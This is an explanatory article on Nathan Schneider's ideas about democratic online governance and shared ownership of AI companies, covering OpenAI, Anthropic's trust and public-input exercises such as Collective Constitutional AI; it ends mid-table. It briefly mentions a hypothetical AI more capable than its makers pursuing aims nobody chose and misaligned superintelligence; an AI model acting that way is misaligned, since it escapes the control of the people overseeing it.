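# Nathan Schneider on democratic and community governance of AI

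## Schneider's ideas about cooperatives and online democracy

Nathan Schneider (born 1984) is an American media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder. He studies cooperatives (enterprises that their members own and govern democratically) and how people govern online groups. Since generative AI came into wide use, he has argued that workers, users and communities should own or govern AI companies and the systems they build. He developed much of the thinking behind that argument before then, by studying email lists, open-source software projects and startups.

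Schneider began as a journalist and was among the first reporters to cover Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality. His book about it, *Thank You, Anarchy*, came out in 2013. He then turned to cooperatives. In November 2015 he and Trebor Scholz, a professor at the New School in New York, organised a two-day conference on platform cooperativism, the idea that the people who work through an online platform, or depend on it, should own it, as drivers might own a ride-hailing app. More than a thousand people came. They edited a collection on the subject, *Ours to Hack and to Own* (2016), and Schneider gathered his reporting on cooperatives in *Everything for Everyone* (2018). At Boulder he leads the Media Economies Design Lab, which tries out ways for people to own and run online businesses democratically. He also helps lead Metagov, a community of researchers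 and practitioners who work on self-government online and have since taken up AI.

### Implicit feudalism

In *Governable Spaces* (2024), Schneider tells a story about a picnic that breaks up in the rain and continues as a group chat. Under the tree, families and friends had decided what to do through glances and murmurs. In the chat, they argue about whether they should have left, and nobody knows what would count as a decision. One person complains crudely, and the person who started the chat removes them.

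Schneider's name for the pattern is implicit feudalism, the tendency of online tools to give founders and administrators nearly unchecked power over a community. His 2021 article *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* lists six features:

1. One person or a small group holds effective control.
2. Authority comes from the founders and the successors they appoint.
3. Members cannot see how those in charge make policies and decisions.
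4. Those in charge can block members from speaking.
5. Leaving is the most forceful way to dissent.
6. In a dispute, members can appeal only to the owner of the platform.

An ordinary group chat fits most of the list. Whoever opens it becomes the administrator, can usually appoint others, and can remove a member without giving a reason. The member can then only leave or write to the messaging company, which is unlikely to care about a minor dispute. The third feature fits less well, since in a chat among twenty friends everybody tends to know who decided what. An administrator who sees the same people at work also has social reasons for restraint. The concept is therefore best taken as a description of formal powers, since how harshly people use them varies widely.

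Even an administrator who wants to give power away can lack the tools to do it. Schneider ran an email discussion group of five hundred people and found that its interface had no way to hold an election, no procedure for disputes and no template for bylaws. He could have improvised a vote, but nothing would have obliged him to carry out a result he disliked.

He treats two large communities as exceptions, Wikipedia and Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system. Debian's developers elect a leader every year under a written constitution and can overrule that leader by a vote. Wikipedia's editors argue about policy on public pages, and on the English edition they elect a committee to settle serious disputes. The first three features are mostly absent in both cases. Schneider says that members of both communities had to work hard, and deliberately, against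 the defaults of their tools. That is fair, but it also limits his claim. These volunteers still managed to build a constitution on top of mailing lists and wiki pages, so the tools make democracy laborious but not impossible.

### Two kinds of voice

Members of a feudal group can usually talk as much as they like unless somebody blocks them. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) tries to identify what they lack. Schneider wrote the paper with Seth Frey, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis. It builds on the work of the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who in 1970 described two options for people unhappy with a firm or an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or express their dissatisfaction, which he called voice.

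Frey and Schneider divide voice into two kinds, affective and effective. Affective voice expresses opinion or feeling and tries to influence those who hear it, but it binds no one. When a customer's angry tweet about a company goes viral, the company may apologise or wait for the anger to pass. Effective voice "brings about a binding effect according to transparent processes". A member of a worker cooperative who votes in a board election is using effective voice, because the count decides who gets the seat even if the managers would have preferred someone else. Petitions can also be effective voice where the rules say that enough signatures force a decision. Frey and Schneider regard debate and voting as complements and do not rank either kind of voice above the other, but they object that commercial platforms offer plenty of affective voice and hardly any effective voice.

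The line between affective and effective voice is not always clear, as Frey and Schneider acknowledge. Moderators on Reddit, the discussion site, once joined a revolt that brought down the company's chief executive. By definition, this was affective voice, because no rule gave the moderators a say in who held the job. Frey and Schneider also suggest that officials who deliberately delay a policy may be exercising effective voice, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of a transparent process.

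Exit matters as much to the argument as voice. Leaving an online group takes one click, and a programmer can copy an open-source project with a single command and start a rival. Hirschman expected departures to put pressure on a firm. Frey and Schneider argue that platforms have weakened that pressure. A user who quits one community in disgust often joins another on the same platform, so the company keeps the user and learns something it can sell to advertisers. People end up choosing among more groups run by fewer companies.

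### Governable spaces, governable stacks and exit to community

Schneider's alternative to the feudal group is the governable space, an online setting whose participants have the means to govern it democratically. His model is an offline group, his mother's garden club, which elected her president. Its bylaws fill eight pages of a thirty-eight-page handbook that also has chapters on hospitality and flower arranging. Rules of this kind had governed the club since the 1960s. Members do not talk in the language of the bylaws, but they can use them to work through a conflict.

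Schneider declines to give democracy a fixed definition and calls it "always a horizon". An orchestra accepts hierarchies that a punk band would not, but the players in both may feel they are moving towards democracy. This makes the idea adaptable, but it also makes it harder to say when a space has failed to be governable, since almost any arrangement could count as a step towards democracy.

A group with good bylaws still depends on the company that runs its software, which can change the terms or close the service. The idea of a governable stack responds to this problem. A stack is the set of layers that a service runs on, from servers up to the app on the screen, and it is governable if the people who rely on it can govern those layers. Schneider uses the idea to write about organising against what he calls digital colonialism.

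In an exit to community, a startup's founders transfer ownership of the company to its users, its workers or other stakeholders. The word "exit" comes from startup finance and has little to do with Hirschman. Startup investors expect to get their money out eventually, normally when a larger firm buys the company or when it lists its shares on a stock market. An exit to community replaces that sale or listing, so a business can begin with ordinary investors and become something like a cooperative later, once it has users who might want to own it. If the transfer includes voting rights, users who could previously only complain to the firm gain effective voice over all of it.

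### The argument of *Governable Spaces*

The book combines these ideas into an argument about democracy in general. It argues that software defaults shape people's political habits, that undemocratic habits learned online spread into the rest of political life, and that different designs could teach self-government instead. These three claims are not equally well supported.

There is decent evidence for the claim that online tools leave ordinary members out by default. Frey and Schneider cite a 2019 study by Joseph Seering and colleagues of dozens of moderators on three platforms, who often made decisions with little feedback from anyone else. Whether the tools also form habits is a separate question, because people who prefer strong leadership may simply choose groups that have it. Schneider concedes that he comes close to technological determinism, the error of treating a device as the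 sole cause of a social outcome. He responds that people who practise governing themselves can also remake their tools and the business models behind them.

Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, thought that Americans learned to run a republic by running clubs and associations. Schneider points to later research that finds democratic government and everyday associations occurring together in many countries, and to causal "spillover effects", in which taking part in local democratic activities makes people more likely to get involved in government. His historical examples include the English Chartists, factory workers who demanded the right to vote. They set up cooperative stores in which every customer had a vote, partly to practise and prove their democratic skills.

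All of this concerns the benefits of practising democracy, mostly face to face. Schneider also claims in the book that years of living under administrators online have made people more tolerant of autocratic executives and politicians. His evidence is largely timing. Online networks spread shortly before the new generation of aspiring autocrats rose, and one analysis he cites found that the share of the world's people living in autocracies grew from 49 to 70 percent between 2011 and 2021. Many other things happened in those years, and he mentions several, including inequality, corruption and migration. He presents bad online design as one contributing cause, which is plausible, but the evidence does not show how much it contributed.

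Schneider supports the last premise, that better designs would teach self-government, mainly with examples. As a teenager he attended an unusually democratic public high school, where he helped set the rules at weekly town meetings and led the design of a new admission policy after a court struck down the old one. Taiwan's government and the city of Barcelona have adopted digital platforms for public deliberation, though he notes that most such experiments are only advisory. Communities built on cryptocurrency have invented new ways of voting, but he calls much of that world "unabashedly plutocratic". The protest movements of 2011, which he knew at first hand, practised self-government in the streets but kept hardly any of their gains. These cases show that people will try to govern themselves, but they are weaker evidence about whether a new feature in a chat app would change anyone's habits.

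The most serious difficulty is that most people may not want to help govern their online groups. Someone who belongs to thirty groups will not read thirty sets of bylaws, and when leaving takes one click, a person with a grievance has little reason to stay and campaign for change. In 2009, Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30 percent of them took part. In the final vote, in December 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users voted. Most of those who voted opposed the company's plans, which included abolishing the voting, but Facebook carried them out anyway.

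A defender of Schneider can answer that the threshold was close to impossible to meet, and that people had no reason to turn out for a vote that would almost certainly not count. Self-government also doesn't have to mean constant referendums. The garden club elects a president and then spends most of its time gardening, and Schneider draws on the Trinidadian writer C. L. R. James, who imagined labour unions filling offices by lot, as the ancient Greeks did. This reply is strongest where leaving is hard, such as when someone's work or friendships are tied to one platform. Members of a hobby forum with a dozen rivals may need only the ability to leave.

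### AI as a governance challenge

Schneider applies the same outlook to AI, treating it as a problem of who governs a powerful industry. Much of his 2026 writing on AI responds to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and human dignity. In *Two popes, two industrial revolutions*, Schneider (2026) compares it with *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on labour and industry, and finds a precedent for AI in that tradition's support for guilds, cooperatives and wider ownership. In the essay, also published as *Pope Leo Positions AI As The Biggest Test Of Christian Ethics*, he suggests that governments could encourage better ownership designs or "outright require them for high-risk industries like AI".

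Schneider's worry about lost skills also extends to AI. In *Three questions on AI for you, from Pope Leo*, written after a discussion at his church, he suggests that people ask whether a tool is keeping them from a relationship, making a decision they should make themselves, or depriving them of a chance to learn. He applies the test to himself and admits that he misses the interview transcribers he hired before he gave that work to AI.

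Schneider dismisses predictions that AI will save the world or end it, complaining of "apocalyptic nonsense" from "boosters and doomers alike". His *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses* argues that countering such secular apocalypses is a central theme of the pope's encyclical. He does not think AI is safe, however. *Is a chatbot a tool or a person?*, his February 2026 essay for the Catholic magazine America, discusses the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape the character of its model, Claude. He accepts the company's view that addressing the model as a person is a safer way to get good behaviour from it, and he mentions that a badly behaved model might produce bioweapons or malware. He thinks the greatest danger is that a system trained on human conduct could amplify "the most dangerous parts of us". He also thinks that treating Claude as a person exposes a contradiction in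 leaving AI to for-profit companies.

That essay does not discuss the scenario that most worries many AI safety researchers, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues aims that none of them chose. Democratic ownership would change who instructs a model, but the new owners would still need some way to make it follow their instructions. They might also feel the competitive pressure that Schneider blames for companies' rushed development of AI. A cooperative's members might be more willing than shareholders to slow down, but that depends on how seriously they take a risk that he tends to discuss as a kind of bad religion.

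The encyclical has drawn a similar criticism. Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging document never discusses the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligent AI, and thinks readers will infer that the danger is too remote to matter. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* points out that *Antiqua et Nova*, a church document from January 2025, had already discussed catastrophic risk and artificial general intelligence. The Catholic tradition that Schneider draws on can therefore accommodate the subject.

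## Shared ownership and control of AI companies

Schneider sets out his main proposal for the companies that already build AI in *Shared Code*, an essay he wrote with Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein of the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. Stein's blog dates the essay to 23 October 2024. The organisation had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on democratic practices for AI. In *Democratizing AI*, his short announcement of the essay, Schneider described the next step as "bringing democracy into companies themselves".

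The authors of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* begin by separating four things that people mean by democratising AI:

- **Use:** more people get access to AI, for instance through free services or open-source models.
- **Development:** the public helps to shape the systems.
- **Benefits:** new kinds of investment and institution spread the risks and rewards more widely.
- **Governance:** more people share in decisions, including how to trade safety against innovation.

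The list comes from *Democratising AI*, a paper by Seger, Ovadya, Siddarth and colleagues, who point out that the goals sometimes conflict. For example, a company that lets anyone download a model widens its use, but no later vote can withdraw it. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein focus mostly on governance and, to a lesser extent, on benefits.

### Why a public mission might not last

They object to ordinary startups because the investors need a sale or a stock-market listing, and the pursuit of profit then pulls the company away from any public mission it began with. An exit to community is meant to avoid this. They mention Etsy, an online marketplace that, under pressure from investors, gave up on becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests).

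*Who should control AI?* (2025), by the writer Elle Griffin, recounts the history of OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped for $1 billion in donations, but three years later it had raised $137 million. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn up to 100 times their money. It then withheld technical details of its GPT-3 and GPT-4 models, citing competition, and in 2025 it dropped the cap on returns.

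This is decent evidence that organizations drift from their missions. It also suggests that changing the owners would not remove one cause of the drift. OpenAI turned to investors because donations could not pay for its computing, and a cooperative that wanted to train the most capable models would have the same costs.

### Seats and votes for workers

The mildest reform in the essay is a committee that gives workers a say in decisions managers usually make alone. It would resemble the German works council, an elected body that management must inform and consult, and whose consent it needs on some matters. The committee would include support staff and testers as well as elite engineers.

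Board seats go further, because directors can dismiss the chief executive. In Germany's largest companies, employees' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein cite research finding that this system leads firms to invest more in capital assets and plan further ahead. More investment is an odd argument for using the system in AI companies, which already invest enormous sums in data centres, and people who worry about the pace of AI might not want them to invest more.

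A third option is to give employees' shares extra votes. Suppose employees own a fraction *e* of a company, each of their shares carries ten votes, and every other share carries one. Their part of the total vote is

10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*) = 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*).

If employees' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, employees who own a fraction *e* of the shares cast 10*e*/(1 + 9*e*) of the votes. With 5% of the shares they cast 34.5% of the votes, and they have a majority once they own more than 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%. The delivery company UPS has used shares like these since 1999. Griffin reports that its employees hold about 15% of the stock and 64% of the votes, which matches the formula, and that they have repeatedly voted down investors' attempts to abolish the arrangement.

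The essay's example is Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells. Its magazine, Grow by Ginkgo (2022), had already interviewed Schneider about company ownership. When Ginkgo went public in 2021, it created Class B shares with ten votes each, which only employees and directors may hold. Employees can convert ordinary shares into Class B once a year, and the shares go back to one vote if the employee sells them or leaves. In its annual report for 2025, Ginkgo says it wants a workforce of owners who take a long view and care how people use its technology.

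Schneider, Siddarth and Stein thought that Ginkgo's employees would probably gain majority control of the board over time. By April 2026, this had happened only if the founders count as employees. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that Class B made up 14.4% of the voting shares and carried about 62.8% of the votes. Four founders owned about 91% of Class B, which gave them about 58% of all votes and left the other Class B holders with less than 6%. Class B holders also elect a quarter of the directors on their own, and both nominees for those seats in 2026 were founders.

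Ginkgo expects its workers to inherit control as the founders retire, but on the April figures they would not. If all four founders had left the company and its board that month, the remaining Class B shares would have been about 1.3% of the voting stock, with about 12% of the votes. Class B would also have lost its right to elect a quarter of the board, which requires it to make up at least 2% of all shares. Employees can add to their holdings, and some may own ordinary shares they have yet to convert, but 1.3% is far below the roughly 9.1% needed for half the votes.

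Ginkgo has also shrunk. Fortune (2021) reported that the deal to take it public valued it at more than $15 billion, and the data service Boardroom Alpha put its market value at $610 million in 2026. GeneOnline's *Ginkgo Job Cuts Expected to Affect at Least 35% of Workforce* describes a 2024 restructuring that eliminated more than 400 jobs, and the company ended 2025 with 485 employees. There is no sign that the share structure caused any of this, but the layoffs expose a flaw in it. Workers who lose their jobs also lose their extra votes, so the people with the most reason to object to layoffs have less say in the company afterwards.

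The arrangement also differs from a cooperative, where each member has one vote however much money they have put in. At Ginkgo, an employee with a hundred times as many Class B shares as a colleague has a hundred times as many of those votes. One objection to giving employees control is that they will follow their own financial interests, and the essay concedes that they "cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest", particularly when a small elite stands to make a great deal of money. Extra-vote shares add to this concern because they give the most power to the workers with the most to lose if the company delays a profitable product. A works council or a board seat filled by one vote per worker would avoid that, though the workers would still want their employer to prosper.

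### Councils and juries

Because employees are still a narrow group, Schneider, Siddarth and Stein also propose a stakeholder council, a rotating group of outside experts and members of the public that would take on a company's most contentious decisions. They compare it to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions, but they want something more democratic than a board of appointed experts. Their evidence that such bodies can work includes Belgium's permanent citizens' council.

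The council's power would depend on details the essay leaves open. The council could hold a seat on the company's board, which would give it a voice in the highest decisions but only one vote among several. It could instead have a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does, and have only the powers the contract grants. The essay describes its decisions as ones that "may or may not be binding". In Frey and Schneider's terms, this is the difference between effective and affective voice, so a company could adopt the proposal in full and still give the public only a chance to comment. A council for a chatbot with users in every country would also need a way to choose which of them to represent the public, and the essay mentions both a worldwide sample and a defined group of stakeholders.

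Evaluation juries would have a narrower job. Developers test their models before release, but a test result doesn't settle how much harm is too much. The jurors would be experts in the relevant field, despite the name. If a test found that a chatbot encouraged some lonely users to depend on it, they would score how serious the finding was and judge whether the model had crossed a line. They would gain real power only if the company promised in advance to hold back a model that scored badly, a condition the proposal does not include.

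### Purpose trusts and golden shares

All these reforms let more people take part in decisions, whereas the remaining two restrict some of the decisions a company can make. A purpose trust holds a company for a stated purpose rather than for individual beneficiaries. If it owns the voting shares, its trustees can appoint the board, and nobody can buy the company without their agreement. The clothing company Patagonia moved to this kind of ownership to protect its environmental aims. A golden share is a more limited version, in which an outside organisation holds one share that lets it block specified violations of the company's mission.

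The first arrangement gives power to trustees and the second gives it to the outside organisation, and neither is democratic in itself. A trust can reserve board seats for employees or promise them a share of the profits, but Schneider, Siddarth and Stein accept that under a trust the mission counts for more than any group's interests. They recommend combining a trust, or something like it, with power for workers and users, so that people govern day to day while the most important values stay fixed. This combination runs into trouble when workers disagree with the people protecting the mission.

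### OpenAI in November 2023

They had disagreed at OpenAI less than a year before the essay came out. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company and had a duty to its mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a lack of transparency. Microsoft offered to hire him, and more than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless he was reinstated and the directors who had removed him resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the board left.

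Griffin sees this as an argument for letting employees elect the boards of AI companies. She thinks employees understand the technology best and have held OpenAI to account better than its nonprofit did, and she adds that a law firm later found the board's reasons for the dismissal lacking. She also mentions researchers who left over safety and former employees who signed a 2025 letter in favour of nonprofit control, but this later evidence is weaker because people who have left a company may not think like those who stayed.

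The episode shows that workers can be powerful without any of the reforms in the essay. The letter was affective voice, since no rule obliged the board to obey it, but the staff backed it with a credible threat to leave. The episode shows much less about whether workers would protect the public. The staff had held a financial stake in OpenAI's success since 2019, and they may also have admired Altman or thought that the board had behaved badly. An elected board would almost certainly have kept him, and whether that would have been the right result depends on whether the directors had seen a real danger or were mistaken.

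A golden share would have had the same weakness, since the nonprofit already had stronger power and could not use it against a workforce that was ready to leave. To survive a crisis, a mission lock probably needs the support of much of the staff, or rivals that cannot hire them all.

### Arguments for collective ownership

The public had no vote in any of this. In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), Markus Furendal, a political scientist at Stockholm University, considers whether it should have one. He defines collective ownership more broadly than Schneider does, to include publicly funded laboratories, public funds that hold shares in AI companies, and nationalisation, as well as worker cooperatives. Bostrom mentions some international versions, including a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory.

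Furendal first argues that AI companies owe the public compensation for their training data. The companies trained their models on writing and images that generations of people produced, and he treats this material as a commons that they have fenced off. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* quotes a 2021 internal memo in which some people at Anthropic expressed similar worries. They warned that AI companies used widely distributed human labour, concentrated the profits, and would eventually make that labour obsolete.

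A sceptic can reply that copying a web page leaves it there for others, so an AI company is more like a power plant on a stream that keeps flowing. Furendal answers that the first companies took the data when it was uniquely cheap and plentiful. He says AI-generated text now fills the web, and training on it may degrade later models. Models have kept improving quickly since he wrote, so this worry now looks weaker. He also accepts that the argument justifies only compensation. A tax could fund that without changing who owns the companies.

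He also argues that automation may shrink the income taxes that fund welfare states. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay people dividends as owners, which he thinks would cause less resentment than a tax. He may be right, but shareholders might resent a law that made companies hand over stock about as much as they would a tax.

The other two arguments are about democracy. Furendal borrows one from the political theorist Robert Dahl, who held that if democracy is right for governing a state, it is also right for governing a business. The argument works well for employees, who live under their managers' authority. It is harder to extend to everyone affected by AI, because many industries affect everyone and voters can already elect governments to regulate them. Furendal replies that regulation only lets citizens react to decisions that companies have already made.

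He finds the last argument the most compelling. AI companies could become so rich and influential that governments could no longer regulate or tax them properly, and the milder remedies would then fail too. If he is right, the case for changing who owns them is strong, but it doesn't particularly favour ownership by workers. A worker-owned company worth a trillion dollars could lobby just as hard as any other. Public ownership would spread the gains more widely, but it could also give whoever runs the state control of a powerful technology, and Furendal warns that an undemocratic government could abuse it.

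The usual objection is that collective ownership would slow innovation. Furendal responds that public money has paid for much research and that voters should be able to choose the pace of progress. People worried about dangerous AI might welcome a slower pace, but only if it applied to every developer, because, as Griffin notes, one careful company achieves little if its competitors carry on.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

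OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, describes the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which has become a public benefit corporation. The Foundation also owns a stake in the business, then worth about $130 billion, and plans to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

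Of the four senses of democratisation, this arrangement does most for the sharing of benefits, although the Foundation decides who receives them. It gives workers and users no new votes. The Foundation, which is responsible for the mission, also grows richer as the company does, which Taylor presents as an advantage. This may help the Foundation's charitable work, but it could also make the Foundation slower to stop a profitable product that it thought unsafe.

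Anthropic has gone further towards the essay's idea of a trust. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein called its Long-Term Benefit Trust "a promising early step" but said its strength against shareholders was unproven. The company is also a public benefit corporation, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to mark down its stock. Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft in June, and the company later published its plan for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the company's five classes of share.

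| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders, among others | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |

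The trust therefore has real power. In October its trustees were a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and a fifth seat was empty. The founders elect the other directors and can outvote the public on most other questions. Their share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, complains that neither buying the stock nor paying for a subscription would give anyone much say over the company.

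Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would allow a legal version of what happened at OpenAI, with leadership and staff opposing the people charged with protecting the mission. Employees could then decide the outcome, but only as shareholders whose interests depend partly on the share price. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

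People who doubt that an AI company could share power more widely usually point to its need for capital. *Shared Code* acknowledges that investors are wary of purpose trusts, and that a company normally needs positive cash flow to raise money under one. Anthropic has since become profitable, by Mowshowitz's reading, and has raised $141 billion with its trust in place. It still needs vast amounts of capital. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

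Investors seem more willing to give up votes than profits, however. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, and Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The need for capital is therefore a strong objection to a cooperative whose members keep the profits, but a much weaker one to giving workers or users some of the votes that founders now keep. Still, investors may trust a founder with a record of success more than workers or users they don't know, and only a few companies, such as UPS, have tested whether investors will accept giving such groups votes.

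Sharing control of AI companies would have been easier earlier. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein acknowledge that a company that waits too long to set up a trust may be unable to change course without upsetting powerful people. Outsiders can still influence a mature company. OpenAI had planned to remove its nonprofit from control, but reversed that decision in May 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general. However, those officials had legal authority over the nonprofit as a charity, and they used it to preserve power the nonprofit already had. At Anthropic, shareholders who wanted to give votes to workers or users would generally need the founders' agreement as long as the founders' share lasts.

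## Public input into the rules AI systems follow

People who have no vote in an AI company can still tell it how they want its models to behave. One way is an alignment assembly, in which members of the public deliberate or vote on how AI should behave or be governed. A developer can write the results into a model constitution, the statement of values and rules it trains a model to follow.

Schneider treats assemblies as one tool alongside ownership. He edited a Metagov publication on governing the different parts of an AI system, according to *Collective Governance for AI*, an announcement from his lab, MEDLab. The publication recommends assemblies for setting standards of behaviour and for writing system prompts, the standing instructions a service gives its model before the user types anything. In *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, Siddarth, one of his collaborators at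 the Collective Intelligence Project, called for both deliberation about AI and changes in who owns and governs AI companies, such as exit to community.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an assembly and trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they did it.

They used a survey company to recruit a sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not cover it.

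The participants used Polis, a website that shows people short statements and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For instance, they cut a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way of reporting anything. Many AI agents can now send emails, so that proposal would belong in a vote today.

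To choose among the statements, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement *s* then received a score:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants, and 98% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement. About 82% of all participants support it, but it would fail because its score of 0.49 is below the cutoff of 0.723.

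*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection because a large group cannot push through a rule that the other group dislikes. But it protects a minority only if the software detects it as a group. Deaf participants who voted like everyone else on most statements would not form a separate group, and the others could outvote them on the one statement that mattered most to them. The score also tends to eliminate divisive statements, so the developer is left to settle the most contentious questions.

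The organisers set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits such an instruction. Further training then rewards answers like the ones it picked. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, and kept everything else the same.

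About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and its rules more often described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

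Human raters found the models about equally helpful. According to the paper's text, the standard model had a barely significant lead on harmlessness, although the paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness". The lead was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The public model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the standard model did, by two or three points at every position from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That would fit the participants' request for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views. The public model was more forthcoming about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

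These differences suggest that the constitution affected the model, but Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether the model followed each rule. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on constitutions. The public also had no say in what the model should do when two rules conflicted, because the training left such choices to the model.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, encouraging respect for disability rights. It did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

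### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to a constitution, is a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants looked at prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings, but they did not read the Spec.

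OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This probably overstates how well the Spec itself matched public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences, which likely affected how it read the document. Participants and the model disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

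Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. However, it never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset from the same participants. It records why they preferred an answer, using criteria they rated from −10 to 10. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, which makes it easier to use but removes much of the disagreement.

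Participants could write their own criteria but, unlike Polis users, could not vote on each other's. The scoring rule for the full dataset multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average. This preserves unusual views but gives people's ratings very unequal weight.

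Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 raters. Raters preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The team described the scores as a diagnostic tool and used them to compare GPT-5 models. CoVal let researchers see where a model departs from what a crowd wants, but it did not oblige OpenAI to change the model to match.

The Collective Intelligence Project has moved from writing rules for one model to testing many. Its Global Dialogues ask people around the world about AI, and its Weval platform turns public priorities into tests of models. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its work in 2025, reports six dialogues with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. In a separate exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. They produced 400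 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups.

The organisation says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from the dialogues, and that its evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models. It doesn't name any model that a company changed as a result, so this influence is hard to assess. In its evaluations before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, most of the models gave generic answers to practical questions about civic life, often even when the prompt supplied local context. For 2026, it planned to test AI advice on law and farming in India with Anthropic and the Indian organisation Karya.

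In the dialogues, about 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. This is awkward for supporters of democratic AI, because a developer that followed public opinion might end up giving people less control over their governments.

### Do participants have effective voice?

Frey and Schneider's distinction between affective and effective voice can be used to judge these exercises by who sets the question, whether the result is binding, and whether participants can enforce it. Their paper predates all of the exercises, so applying it this way extends their idea and is not Schneider's own verdict.

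| Exercise | Who set the question | Who decided what to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The organisers chose the topic and first statements; participants added more | The researchers for the experimental model, Anthropic for its products |
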